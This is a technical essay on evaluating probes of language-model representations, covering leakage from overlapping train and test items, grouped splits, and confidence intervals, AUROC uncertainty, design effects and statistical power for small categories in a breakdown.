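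On the real task, Pimentel and colleagues gave one probe only an arbitrary code for each word, so it could learn only which tags went with which words. In English, memorising words in this way removed 82% of the uncertainty, leaving 0.64 of the 3.61 bits. Probes on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, left 0.39 bits. BERT's vectors did better than fastText's in only 5 of 11 languages. They conclude that part of speech is not a very informative property to probe for. Overlap between training and test words should also be especially worrying for this property.

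The argument about language learning applies better to the network than to the probe. If the network learned in pretraining that "table" is a noun, and its vector shares something with the vectors of other nouns, a probe trained on other words can identify it as a noun. But a probe that has only memorized which words the researcher labeled as nouns will fail on new ones. Testing on new words therefore stops the probe from relying on memorized labels, without removing what the network learned about those words in pretraining.

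Pimentel and colleagues would answer that there is no difference in principle, because the probe can only remember a word's label if the vector identifies the word. That is true, but it would also be true of a vector that just spelled the word out. They prove that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, assuming that no two vectors are identical, so the total amount of information can't distinguish a good representation from plain text. They suggest that future work should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction. Success on unseen words after training on a limited number of others seems a reasonable practical measure of it.

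The advice to use the best probe also assumes plenty of data. In some of their estimates, BERT's vector carried less information than the word alone, by 0.06 bits in Basque and 0.13 in Turkish. The true difference can't be negative, and they attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Their Marathi data had only 2,997 training occurrences and 412 test occurrences. An estimate from so little data depends on how well the probe learned as well as on what the vectors contain.

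Hewitt and Liang found that the probe with a hidden layer often mistagged words in names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. The linear probe did this less often. They suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected "ends like a plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe is more accurate overall, so it should mislead researchers less often. Both can be right. Plural proper nouns are rare, so a probe can become more accurate overall while getting worse in that category of a breakdown.

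### Deciding what to keep together

A grouped split puts all related items in either the training set or the test set. The groups may be word types, lemmas, people or anything else whose labels the probe could memorize. The right split depends on the claim. Most words a part-of-speech tagger processes in ordinary English will have appeared in its training data, so a test set with the usual overlap gives a fair estimate of its accuracy. Testing a claim that the network represents nouns as a class requires nouns that the probe was not trained on. A detector of false statements about people may need to be tested on people who don't appear in its training data.

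#### New words and tokens

Keeping test words separate from training words can be easy when labelled words are plentiful. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of i's in "distribution". A computer can label every word in a dictionary this way, so they could use 1,000 words for each count. They split the words into training (70%), development (15%) and test (15%) sets, with no word in more than one set, which left about 150 test words per count.

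Linear probes reached more than 80% accuracy at most layers, although the accuracy of the models' own answers was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Datta and colleagues did not run a control task, because remembering words from training would not help the probe with the test words. The ceiling formula supports their reasoning, as *s* would be zero.

Their further claim that memorisation was structurally impossible is too strong. "Distribution" and "distributions" are different words with the same number of i's, and a split by word type can put them on opposite sides. Many long words also end in the same fragment, and the word-level probe read the vector of that final fragment, so it could learn that words ending in "ization" usually contain at least two i's. A separate test on single tokens, with no token type on both sides of the split, is less open to this problem. Accuracy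 on that test was above 90% in the early layers of the model they examined most closely, so the result probably doesn't depend on shared endings, but grouping by lemma would have been safer.

#### New lemmas

He and colleagues measured the effect of that extra step. Their original split treated variants such as "dog" and "Dog" as separate items, so 37% of the positive test tokens (1,199 of 3,249) had a variant of the same lemma in the training set. They then repeated the analysis with all variants of a word on the same side of the split.

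Median balanced accuracy at the end of training fell from 0.874 to 0.841 for the smaller of two Pythia models and by 0.060 for the larger. The training step at which categories became readable hardly changed, and the median was still step 256 in the smaller model and step 512 in the larger. The study's main finding was about this timing, so it still held.

The exception was nouns for relations, a category with only 14 lemmas. Its balanced accuracy in the smaller model was 0.500 at every checkpoint under the grouped split. He and colleagues conclude that the earlier success came entirely from variants shared between training and test. This convincingly explains the old score, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the category. With a third of the items held out, the probe had about nine lemmas to learn from, which may have been too few.

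#### New people

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and grouped splits for detectors of wrong answers. Each question asked a language model to choose between two scientists, and the same scientist could appear in several questions. One detector was a small neural network that read the model's middle layers. The other removed important words from the question and measured how the model's preference changed, though it also used some of the model's internal states.

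These were the AUROCs for Llama on questions where a separate check had shown that the model knew the relevant facts:

| Detector | People kept together | Questions split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network probe | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Removing words | 0.908 | 0.917 |

The two detectors look equally good on a random split, but the probe does far worse than the other detector when the test set contains new people. The probe had probably learned which people Llama tends to get wrong, which helps only when the same people appear again.

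The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the grouped scores come from testing each fifth of the data in turn, while the random scores come from separate held-out samples, and the two detectors used different random splits. Tong and colleagues also give the probe's grouped score as 0.730 in their text. They say they did not complete the comparison for two other models, Mistral and Qwen, although their table includes figures for both. The Llama result is still hard to explain without leakage, because removing the grouping raised the probe's score by at least 14 points and the other detector's by about one.

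### When overlap lowers the score

Leakage usually makes a probe look better than it is. It has the opposite effect if related items have opposite labels.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts information stored in a language model. Each training passage came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. One version gave the correct answer to a question, and the other gave a wrong answer of the same type, such as a different person.

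A random split often put one version of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The closest training item to a test item was then its partner, which had the opposite label. At layer 8 the probe's accuracy was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy rose to 0.56. At the best layer it was about 0.88, presumably because the two versions differed more clearly there.

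An accuracy of 0.244 on a balanced test therefore suggests a problem with the split. It doesn't mean that the layer lacks the information, and Yen warns against choosing a layer by such scores. Scores below chance can also have other causes. Yen's probes scored well below 0.5 at some layers on a different kind of text, but so did many random directions in the same vectors.

The same thing can happen without matched pairs if the data has small groups with equal numbers of each label. Suppose a researcher collects two true and two false statements on each of many topics. If a true statement goes into the test set, one true and two false statements on that topic are left for training. A probe that has learned only how often statements on each topic are true will lean towards "false" and get the test statement wrong. Holding out a false statement leaves the opposite imbalance, so the probe is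 wrong again.

If each statement has an 80% chance of going into the training set, a probe that knows only the topics would get about 16% of the test statements right:

| Statements per topic | Accuracy from knowing only the topic |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 42% |

The effect fades as the groups grow, because removing one statement from a large group barely changes its balance of labels. A real probe would also pick up some information about truth, so its score would be higher than these. Putting all of a topic's statements in either the training set or the test set solves the problem, because the probe then never trains on labels for the test topics.

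Balanced data on ambiguous words carries the same risk. If "walk" occurs ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, holding out one noun leaves nine nouns and ten verbs for training. A data set that also contains many unambiguous words will have both kinds of leakage. Their effects on the overall score can partly cancel out, so a believable score doesn't prove that the split was sound.

### What grouping leaves to test

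In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) checked for leakage in a probe that detects violations of written rules, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Each case combined a rule with a description of what someone did. They had split the data by case, so 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. Restricting the test to the other 32% made almost no difference, with AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.956 for the two versions.

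This result is weak evidence that the probe can handle new rules, because their other experiments suggest that it was ignoring the rules, so having seen a rule before could hardly help it. The probe's average AUROC was about 0.955 when the rule was deleted from every case, compared with 0.952 when it was present. Substituting a rule from an unrelated area gave the same result. With the rule but no description, the AUROC was only 0.563.

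Grouping by the source of the text mattered much more. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a probe on ten of eleven data sets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each data set. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes fitted on the same source as the test. A grouped split removes only the kind of dependence that the researcher chose to group by.

Even with the right groups, the overall score can stay the same while the scores for individual areas become unreliable. The corpus covered 20 areas of regulation, with 16 to 100 test pairs each. If the shared rules were spread evenly, the restriction would leave about 32 pairs in the largest areas and 5 in the smallest. Five violations and five compliant cases give 25 comparisons, so the AUROC can only move in steps of 0.04, and a fairly good probe could score 1.0 with little luck. An area left with a single case would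 have no AUROC, because the measure needs at least one violation and one compliant case.

The average can also hide a large change in a single area. If 0.962 and 0.956 are averages over the 20 areas, a drop of 0.12 in one area would account for the whole difference. Such a drop is most likely to go unnoticed in a small area, where it is also most likely to result from chance in which cases remained.

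The central difficulty with grouped splits on small data is that removing the overlap between training and test words shrinks the cells, which are then too noisy to show the effect of the overlap. He and colleagues could measure a typical loss of three or four points because they had 35 categories to compare. In a category with seven positive test tokens, a single token changes the balanced accuracy by 1/7 ÷ 2, or about seven points, which is more than the leakage they found.

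The difficulty is worse in the speech study. Keeping only the test-clean words that are missing from the 100-hour set would leave about 1,270 occurrences, mostly of names and other rare words that occur once or twice. Requiring new recordings, new words and five occurrences per word would probably exclude every plural noun, including "hearts".

A researcher could instead test the probe on new recordings and new words separately. Test-clean can provide the new recordings. To test new words, the researcher could remove a fifth of the nouns and verbs, in all their forms, from the data used to fit the word probe, then test the probe on their many occurrences in the 100 hours. That would give about 150 unseen nouns but only ten unseen verbs. To fill the cell for predicting one [ɪz] verb from another, the ten would need to include both "arise" and "possess", which has about a 3% chance of happening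 if the verbs are chosen at random. The researcher could include both deliberately, or rotate the held-out fifth until every word has been held out, but the cell would still contain only those two verbs.

If the data allows both kinds of split, it helps to report both scores and the number of groups they are based on. In the comparison above, Tong and colleagues had about 1,080 questions for Llama, but only about 335 groups when the questions were grouped by person. A test on a fifth of them would have around 215 questions and 67 groups, and the number of groups better indicates how much evidence there is about new people.

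## How uncertain is a score from a few items, and how many are enough?

A probe that gets 16 of 20 test words right is 80% accurate on those words, but researchers usually want to know how well it would do on all words of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and the same idea works for probes. Another 20 words from the population would probably have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score varies from sample to sample.

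### The usual formula and where it fails

Suppose a probe gets each word right with probability *p*, and score each word 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is *p*. A right answer is 1 − p above the average and a wrong one is *p* below it, so the variance of one word's score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging *n* independent words divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

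SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true *p* is unknown, so researchers normally use the observed accuracy instead. For a probe that gets 16 of 20 items right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 0.089. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 0.62 to 0.98.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages approach as the sample grows. With few items, or a score near 0% or 100%, the distribution of the average is still far from a bell curve. For 19 of 20, the formula gives an interval from 0.85 to 1.05, which includes impossible accuracies above 1. For 8 of 8, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though eight words are too few to prove that the probe never makes a mistake.

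These intervals also miss the true value far too often. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 95% and the test has 20 words. The probe gets all 20 right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the interval is then 100% to 100%, which excludes 95%. Unusually low scores add a few more misses, so the 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated data sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and true accuracies from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They give no minimum size at which the formula becomes safe, because this depends on the data. They argue that there is little reason to look for one, since better intervals are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples.

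### Two better intervals

The usual formula calculates the standard error as if the observed accuracy were the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy *p* for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at *p* itself. Solving for *p* gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy and z = 1.96. For 16 of 20, this is 0.75 ± 0.17, or 0.58 to 0.92. The centre has moved from 0.80 towards 0.5, and it moves further when there are fewer items.

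The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. For a probe that gets 16 of 20 items right, it runs from 0.56 to 0.94. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.56 would get 16 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 0.94 would get 16 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. If a probe gets all n items right, the lower limit is the accuracy p at which pⁿ = 0.025, which is 0.63 for 8 items and 0.88 for 30.

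| Correct | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 0.62–0.98 | 0.58–0.92 | 0.56–0.94 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.85–1.05 | 0.76–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 |
| 30 of 30 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.68–1.00 | 0.63–1.00 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.21–1.00 | 0.03–1.00 |

A cell with one word, such as "hearts", is therefore compatible with almost any accuracy.

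Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but are often wider than they need to be. Wilson intervals contain it about 95% of the time on average, but can fall somewhat below that in particular cases. In the example with 20 words and a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true value 92% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 16 correct out of 20, both give 0.58 to 0.92. Clopper–Pearson's guarantee is worth the extra width when a claim depends on a perfect score in a small cell. Sadhu and colleagues, who audited the probe for rule violations, never report a ceiling score as 1.0 and give a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

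### The uncertainty of an AUROC

AUROC compares every positive item with every negative one. With 18 positives and 13 negatives, there are 234 comparisons, but they come from only 31 items. If the probe scores one negative above every positive, all 18 of that negative's comparisons are wrong.

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that allows for this. If *A* is the AUROC and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, then

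SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋))

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above a random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The formula approximates them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.731 on those 31 items. Q₁ is then 0.576 and Q₂ is 0.617. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.197, 0.709 and 0.996, which add up to 1.90. Dividing by 234 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.09, so the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.91. The probe is probably better than chance, but it could be mediocre or very good. Treating the 234 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of 0.03.

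This formula also fails at a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero. A small cell with an AUROC of 1.0 needs a different method, or at least a reported count of its positives and negatives.

### Repeated words count for less

All these formulas assume independent items, but occurrences of the same word usually have similar vectors, so a probe tends to get them all right or all wrong.

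The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the result on one occurrence of a word provides no information about the result on another, and 1 if the probe always gets all occurrences of a word right or all of them wrong. Suppose every word occurs *m* times and a single result has variance *s*². The variance of a word's total score is

ms² + m(m − 1)ρs² = ms²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first term comes from the individual occurrences and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of them. Without the correlation, the total would be *ms*², so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of occurrences by it gives the effective sample size:

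effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test set has 100 occurrences of 10 words and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.09 instead of the 0.04 that 100 independent items would give.

Collecting more occurrences of the same words soon adds little. With 100 occurrences of each word, the test set grows to 1,000 items, but the effective size rises only to 19.8. It cannot exceed the number of distinct words divided by ρ, which here is 20. A hundred different words with one occurrence each would have an effective size of 100.

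Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real evaluation results. The first data set contained school maths problems made from templates, with many variants of each. When Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the second kind of test had an effective size of about 13 problems.

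The simple formula predicted that using 10 templates would increase the standard deviation 2.8-fold, but the measured increase was 3.5-fold. It was larger because tests with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, so they resembled one another more than the formula assumes. After correcting for this, Qiu's prediction was almost exact. The same correction can matter for small grammatical categories. If a test included every Portuguese article, the only remaining uncertainty would be about how the probe handles their occurrences, because the choice of articles would add none.

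Estimating ρ is better than guessing it. In Qiu's second data set, of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was below 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random, a much smaller loss than with the maths templates.

A small test set has too few words for a good estimate of ρ, but a larger corpus may have enough. Qiu recommends using several problems from each of at least 15 sources. Gauthier and colleagues' 100 hours of speech contain hundreds of suitable nouns, so a researcher could estimate ρ from them and use it to judge the uncertainty of a score from the few nouns in the held-out set. The estimate might be somewhat off, because the word probe was trained on the 100 hours and may behave differently on them than on held-out speech.

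### Resampling whole words or facts

Researchers can also account for repeated words without calculating ρ. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average score within each word before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ over words (Σ over occurrences (score − average))²)

Suppose the 20 test items are five occurrences each of four words. The probe gets every occurrence of three words right but only one occurrence of the fourth, so it scores 16 out of 20, or 0.8. Each right answer is 0.2 above that average and each wrong one is 0.8 below it. These differences add up to 1 for each of the first three words and −3 for the fourth, so the standard error is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 20, or 0.17. The formula for independent items gave 0.09.

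Miller found differences of similar size in language-model tests. Clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the error on a maths test with the same questions in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for doing such calculations routinely.

The bootstrap is more flexible. The researcher creates many artificial test sets by drawing items at random from the real one, putting each item back after drawing it, and calculates the score on each set. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. If items come in groups, the researcher has to draw whole groups.

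Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used this method for probes that detect wrong medical answers. Their test set had 100 facts, each in two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. They drew facts at random 1,000 times, always keeping both versions together. The weakest of the four models had an AUROC of 0.733 (interval 0.67 to 0.79), and the strongest had 0.802 (interval 0.74 to 0.86). They point out that overlapping intervals don't show that two results are equal.

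Mishra and colleagues say that treating the two versions as independent would make the intervals too narrow. They are right if the probe tends to rank both versions of a fact well or both badly. But if some questions raise or lower the scores of both versions, keeping the versions together makes the interval narrower, because AUROC depends on the difference between correct and wrong answers. Resampling whole facts handles either case. For the strongest model, the Hanley–McNeil formula, which ignores the pairing, also gives 0.74 to 0.86, so the pairing apparently made little difference. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same test facts, and an interval calculated for that layer doesn't correct for this choice.

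The study included a partial replication on another collection of exam questions, with only 20 test facts. With 20 facts and an AUROC of 0.75, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.08, or an interval of roughly ±0.15. On these facts, a change of writing style lowered AUROC by 0.107 on average, similar to the 0.095 in the main experiment. Averaging over four models and three styles makes this figure steadier than a single score, but all of those scores depend on the same 20 facts.

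#### Too few groups to resample

Resampling can't show how much a probe's score varies from word to word if the test set has hardly any words. With a single word, every artificial test set contains only that word, so the interval has no width. The interval also has no width if the probe gets every word right, because every artificial score is 100%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, both the bootstrap and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small.

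Qiu measured how the problem grows as the number of groups falls. For 100 maths problems from 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. For 40 programming tasks, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other data, raised the rate to at least 93% in both cases. This held when the score was the average success rate of single attempts, but the method was less reliable when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

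Another solution is to score each group of related cases as one item. In one experiment, Sadhu and colleagues wrote sets of four cases by combining two rules with two descriptions, and counted a set as correct only if a detector got all four cases right. A language model that reasoned step by step solved 74.4% of a sample of about 40 sets. The Wilson interval was 58.9% to 85.4%, based on about 40 sets rather than 160 independent cases.

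### How many items are enough?

The number of items needed depends on what the researcher wants to find out. About 60 independent items are enough to estimate a single accuracy of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points requires about 250.

Comparing two cells takes more. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% on nouns and 70% on verbs, and the test set has *n* of each. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.16 + 0.21) / n). Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all samples would give a smaller one and miss it. To succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. This success rate is the test's statistical power, and 80% is the customary minimum. Solving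 for *n* gives

n = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290

That is 290 independent items per cell, or over 10,000 for 36 cells with separate items. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| True accuracies | Items per cell | Items for 36 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 700 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 2,800 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 10,400 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 39,000 |

Repeated words raise these numbers further. If each word occurs ten times and ρ is 0.5, the requirement rises from 10,400 items to about 57,000 occurrences, more than all the roughly 53,000 words in test-clean. Even with unlimited recordings, each cell would need at least 290 × 0.5, or 145, different words. Gauthier and colleagues had 52 verbs in total, only two of them with the ending [ɪz]. Their study compared ranks instead of accuracies and used the same words in several cells, so its requirements would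 not be exactly the same. Even so, a five-hour test set could not realistically confirm moderate differences between all 36 cells.

#### What happens with fewer

With 20 items per cell, the chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70% is about 11%. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not the difference exists.

A significant result would also overstate the difference. The standard error is 0.136, so an observed difference has to be at least 27 points to be significant, but the true difference is only 10. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a comparison of two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer system B. A test with 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. At least 18 of the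 25 have to choose B for the result to be significant in B's favour, so any such result shows a preference of 72% or more.

Only extreme differences can be detected between very small cells. Fisher's exact test compares two proportions without assuming a bell curve. With five items in each cell, the proportions must differ by at least 80 percentage points to be significant under this test. A result of 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 is barely significant, and 5 of 5 against 2 of 5 is not.

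#### Comparing two differences

Breakdowns often lead to claims that compare one difference with another, for example that the accuracy gap between nouns and verbs is larger for words ending in [z] than for words ending in [s]. Such a comparison involves four accuracies, and the uncertainty of all four adds up.

Suppose the probe gets 80% of nouns and 70% of verbs with [z] right, and 80% of both with [s]. The gap between nouns and verbs is then 10 points for [z] and zero for [s]. Detecting the difference between these gaps takes about 540 independent words in each of the four cells, or nearly 2,200 in total, compared with 580 in total for the [z] gap alone. If the [s] gap is 5 points instead of zero, the difference is half as large, and detecting it takes about 2,250 words per cell.

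If one gap is significant and the other isn't, that doesn't show that the two gaps differ. Two equal gaps can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, especially if one cell has fewer words.

#### Testing two probes on the same items

Comparing two probes takes fewer items if both are scored on the same words. Some words are hard for any probe, and comparing the probes word by word cancels out this shared difficulty.

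McNemar's test uses only the items on which two probes disagree. If *b* is the number that only the first probe gets right and *c* is the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose two probes get 32 and 25 of the same 40 words right. If the scores are treated as coming from separate samples, the difference is 1.76 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. But if the first probe is right on eight words that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on only one that the first gets wrong, then χ² is (8 − 1)²/(8 + 1), or 5.4, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance. The difference is also significant by an exact calculation, which gives a 3.9% chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good probes.

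If two probes have true accuracies of 80% and 70%, a paired test needs about 150 items when the probes are both right or both wrong on 80% of them, and about 75 when they agree on 90%. If their errors are unrelated, it needs about 290, the same number an unpaired test needs for each probe. A significant result also requires at least six items on which the probes disagree. Five disagreements in the same direction give a χ² of 5, which would normally count as significant, but they are not significant by an exact calculation.

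Pairing is useful for comparing two layers, models or probes. It is usually impossible within a breakdown, such as nouns against verbs, because the groups contain different words. An exception is a set of words that occur in both classes, such as the 78 that Houghton and colleagues used. With such a set, a researcher can compare the results for "walk" as a noun and as a verb.

### Planning a test before running it

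Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference and a rate of agreement, generates thousands of artificial data sets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it detects the difference. To account for repeated words, the simulation can give each artificial word its own accuracy. The assumptions can come from validation data. On a well-known question-answering test, agreement between models on the validation set closely matched their agreement on the test set.

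They applied this kind of analysis to GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. The smallest test, with 147 items, could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more, but the average improvement researchers had claimed on it was 1.7 points. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements in the papers they examined came from comparisons with enough statistical power.

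Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed an early method specifically for probes. It estimates how much data a researcher needs to compare two setups, such as the same probe on two networks:

1. Collect a small pilot data set and measure the accuracy of both setups.
2. If the accuracies are almost the same, check whether there is any real difference to detect, for example by repeating the pilot.
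3. Otherwise, take half the difference as the largest acceptable error and use a formula from learning theory to calculate how many training items would keep the error below it.
4. Add validation and test items in fixed proportions. In their experiments, each of these sets was a quarter the size of the training set.

The formula in the third step gives a limit on how far a fitted probe's accuracy is likely to be from that of the best possible probe of the same kind. The limit is proportional to √(log(*F*) / n), where *F* depends mainly on how many different probes the computer can represent.

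Zhu and colleagues checked the recommendations with McNemar's test and simulated power. In one comparison, they probed for past and present tense in BERT and in GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to distinguish them reliably, but 4,096 sentences, corresponding to 16,384 training sentences, were enough. The recommended training set ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million sentences, depending on the pilot. In another comparison, between BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text, 256 test sentences and 1,024 training sentences were enough, but the recommended training set ranged from 17,000 to 50,000 sentences.

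The recommended amounts were always sufficient in these cases, but this check can't detect recommendations that are far too large. The recommendations vary widely because they depend on the square of the pilot difference. One pilot with a difference of 0.9 points, instead of the usual 3 to 5, produced the recommendation of 4.6 million sentences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this instability and attribute it to probes that could have fitted their training data better.

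The theory also contains a mistake. For a probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, the number of possible probes is given as 2³² × 769, but it should be 2³² to the power of 769. Correcting this would raise the recommendation for the comparison with the damaged BERT from 22,000 training sentences to nearly 8 million. The published recommendations therefore lack the theoretical guarantee that motivated them, and the evidence that the recommended sizes are large enough comes from the power simulations.

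The method was also not designed for breakdowns. It gives one size for a whole data set and does not account for how many items each category contains or whether they repeat the same words. It can't compare different tasks either, because McNemar's test only works when both setups label the same items. The most useful part today is the general procedure of running a pilot, checking that there is a difference worth measuring, and then simulating the power of larger test sets.

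### A test that no small category passed

Before running any experiments for their audit, Sadhu and colleagues decided that their probe would have to beat the best of several simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation. The baselines included word counts, text length and a measure of sentiment learned from film reviews. An area counted only if the 95% interval for the probe's lead in AUROC excluded zero after a correction for testing many areas at once.

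The probe passed in 11 areas, one short of the target. All 11 had 100 test pairs. None of the five smaller areas passed, and neither did four of the fifteen areas with 100 pairs:

| Test pairs in the area | Areas | Passed | Probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 11 | +0.001 to +0.070 |
| 72 | 1 | 0 | −0.003 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 | +0.002 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 | −0.030 and +0.008 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | −0.012 |

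Small size made it harder for an area to pass, though it may not fully explain why the small areas failed. In the area with 16 pairs, the probe's AUROC was 0.875, with a standard error of about 0.06 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. In the areas that passed, the probe led the baseline by between 0.025 and 0.070. A typical lead would therefore have been hard to detect with 16 pairs, even though comparing the probe and the baseline on the same cases reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

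But the probe had hardly any lead in the small areas. It scored below the best baseline in three of them and was at most 0.008 ahead in the other two. An area with 100 pairs and a lead of 0.012 also failed. In some areas, the baseline was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 in the area with 72 pairs, which left the probe little room to do better. Sadhu and colleagues also attribute the failures to a mixture of small samples, near-perfect baselines and narrow margins, and note that two of the full-size areas don't fit any simple explanation.

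The experiment with sets of four cases had 25 sets in each of eight areas. The researchers decided this was too few to test the areas separately and reported only the combined results.

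## Why are the best and worst categories in a breakdown often wrong?

Suppose a probe gets 80% of words right in the long run in every category, and a researcher tests it on ten independent words in each of 36 categories. The probe has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of getting all ten right in any one category, and a 1 − 0.893³⁶, or about 98%, chance of doing so in at least one of the 36. Its chance of getting five or fewer right is 3.3% in any one category and about 70% in at least one. The researcher will therefore probably find one category at 100% and another at 50% or lower, although the probe is equally good at both.

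Larger cells make such extremes much rarer:

| Items in each of 36 cells | At least one cell at 100% | At least one cell at 50% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 70% |
| 20 | 34% | 9% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Real breakdowns show the same pattern. When Sadhu and colleagues restricted their test to cases with unfamiliar rules, eight areas of regulation kept 30 or fewer cases, and the probe's AUROC was 1.0 in all eight. These areas had scored at least 0.92 before the restriction, so the probe was good there but probably not perfect. The one sharp drop, from 0.909 to 0.731, was in an area with 31 cases left. Data protection law kept 97 cases, and its AUROC changed only from 0.863 to 0.880. Some of the drop to 0.731 may be real, but a score singled out for being the lowest of 19 is poor evidence of a real drop.

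### Ranking categories partly ranks their sizes

If cells differ in size, the small ones tend to have both the highest and the lowest scores. Suppose 18 cells have 10 words each, another 18 have 100 each, and the true accuracy is 80% in all of them. There is an 87% chance that at least one small cell scores 100%, and a 90% chance that at least one scores 60% or lower. A cell with 100 words will almost never score that high or that low.

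*Leading the field* (2014) describes the same bias in awards for the best school and proposes averaging the scores of the same number of randomly chosen pupils from each school, with that number set by the size of the smallest school. Equally good schools then have an equal chance of winning. The same rule would make a ranking of cells fair but not accurate, because if the smallest cell had two words, the researcher would have to judge every cell on two words and discard the rest.

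Another approach is to keep all the data and give small groups less weight. *SubROC* (2025) presents a way to search for subgroups in which a classifier does unusually well or badly. AUROC doesn't depend on a subgroup's size, but it is noisier in small subgroups, so the method adds significance tests and gives larger subgroups more weight.

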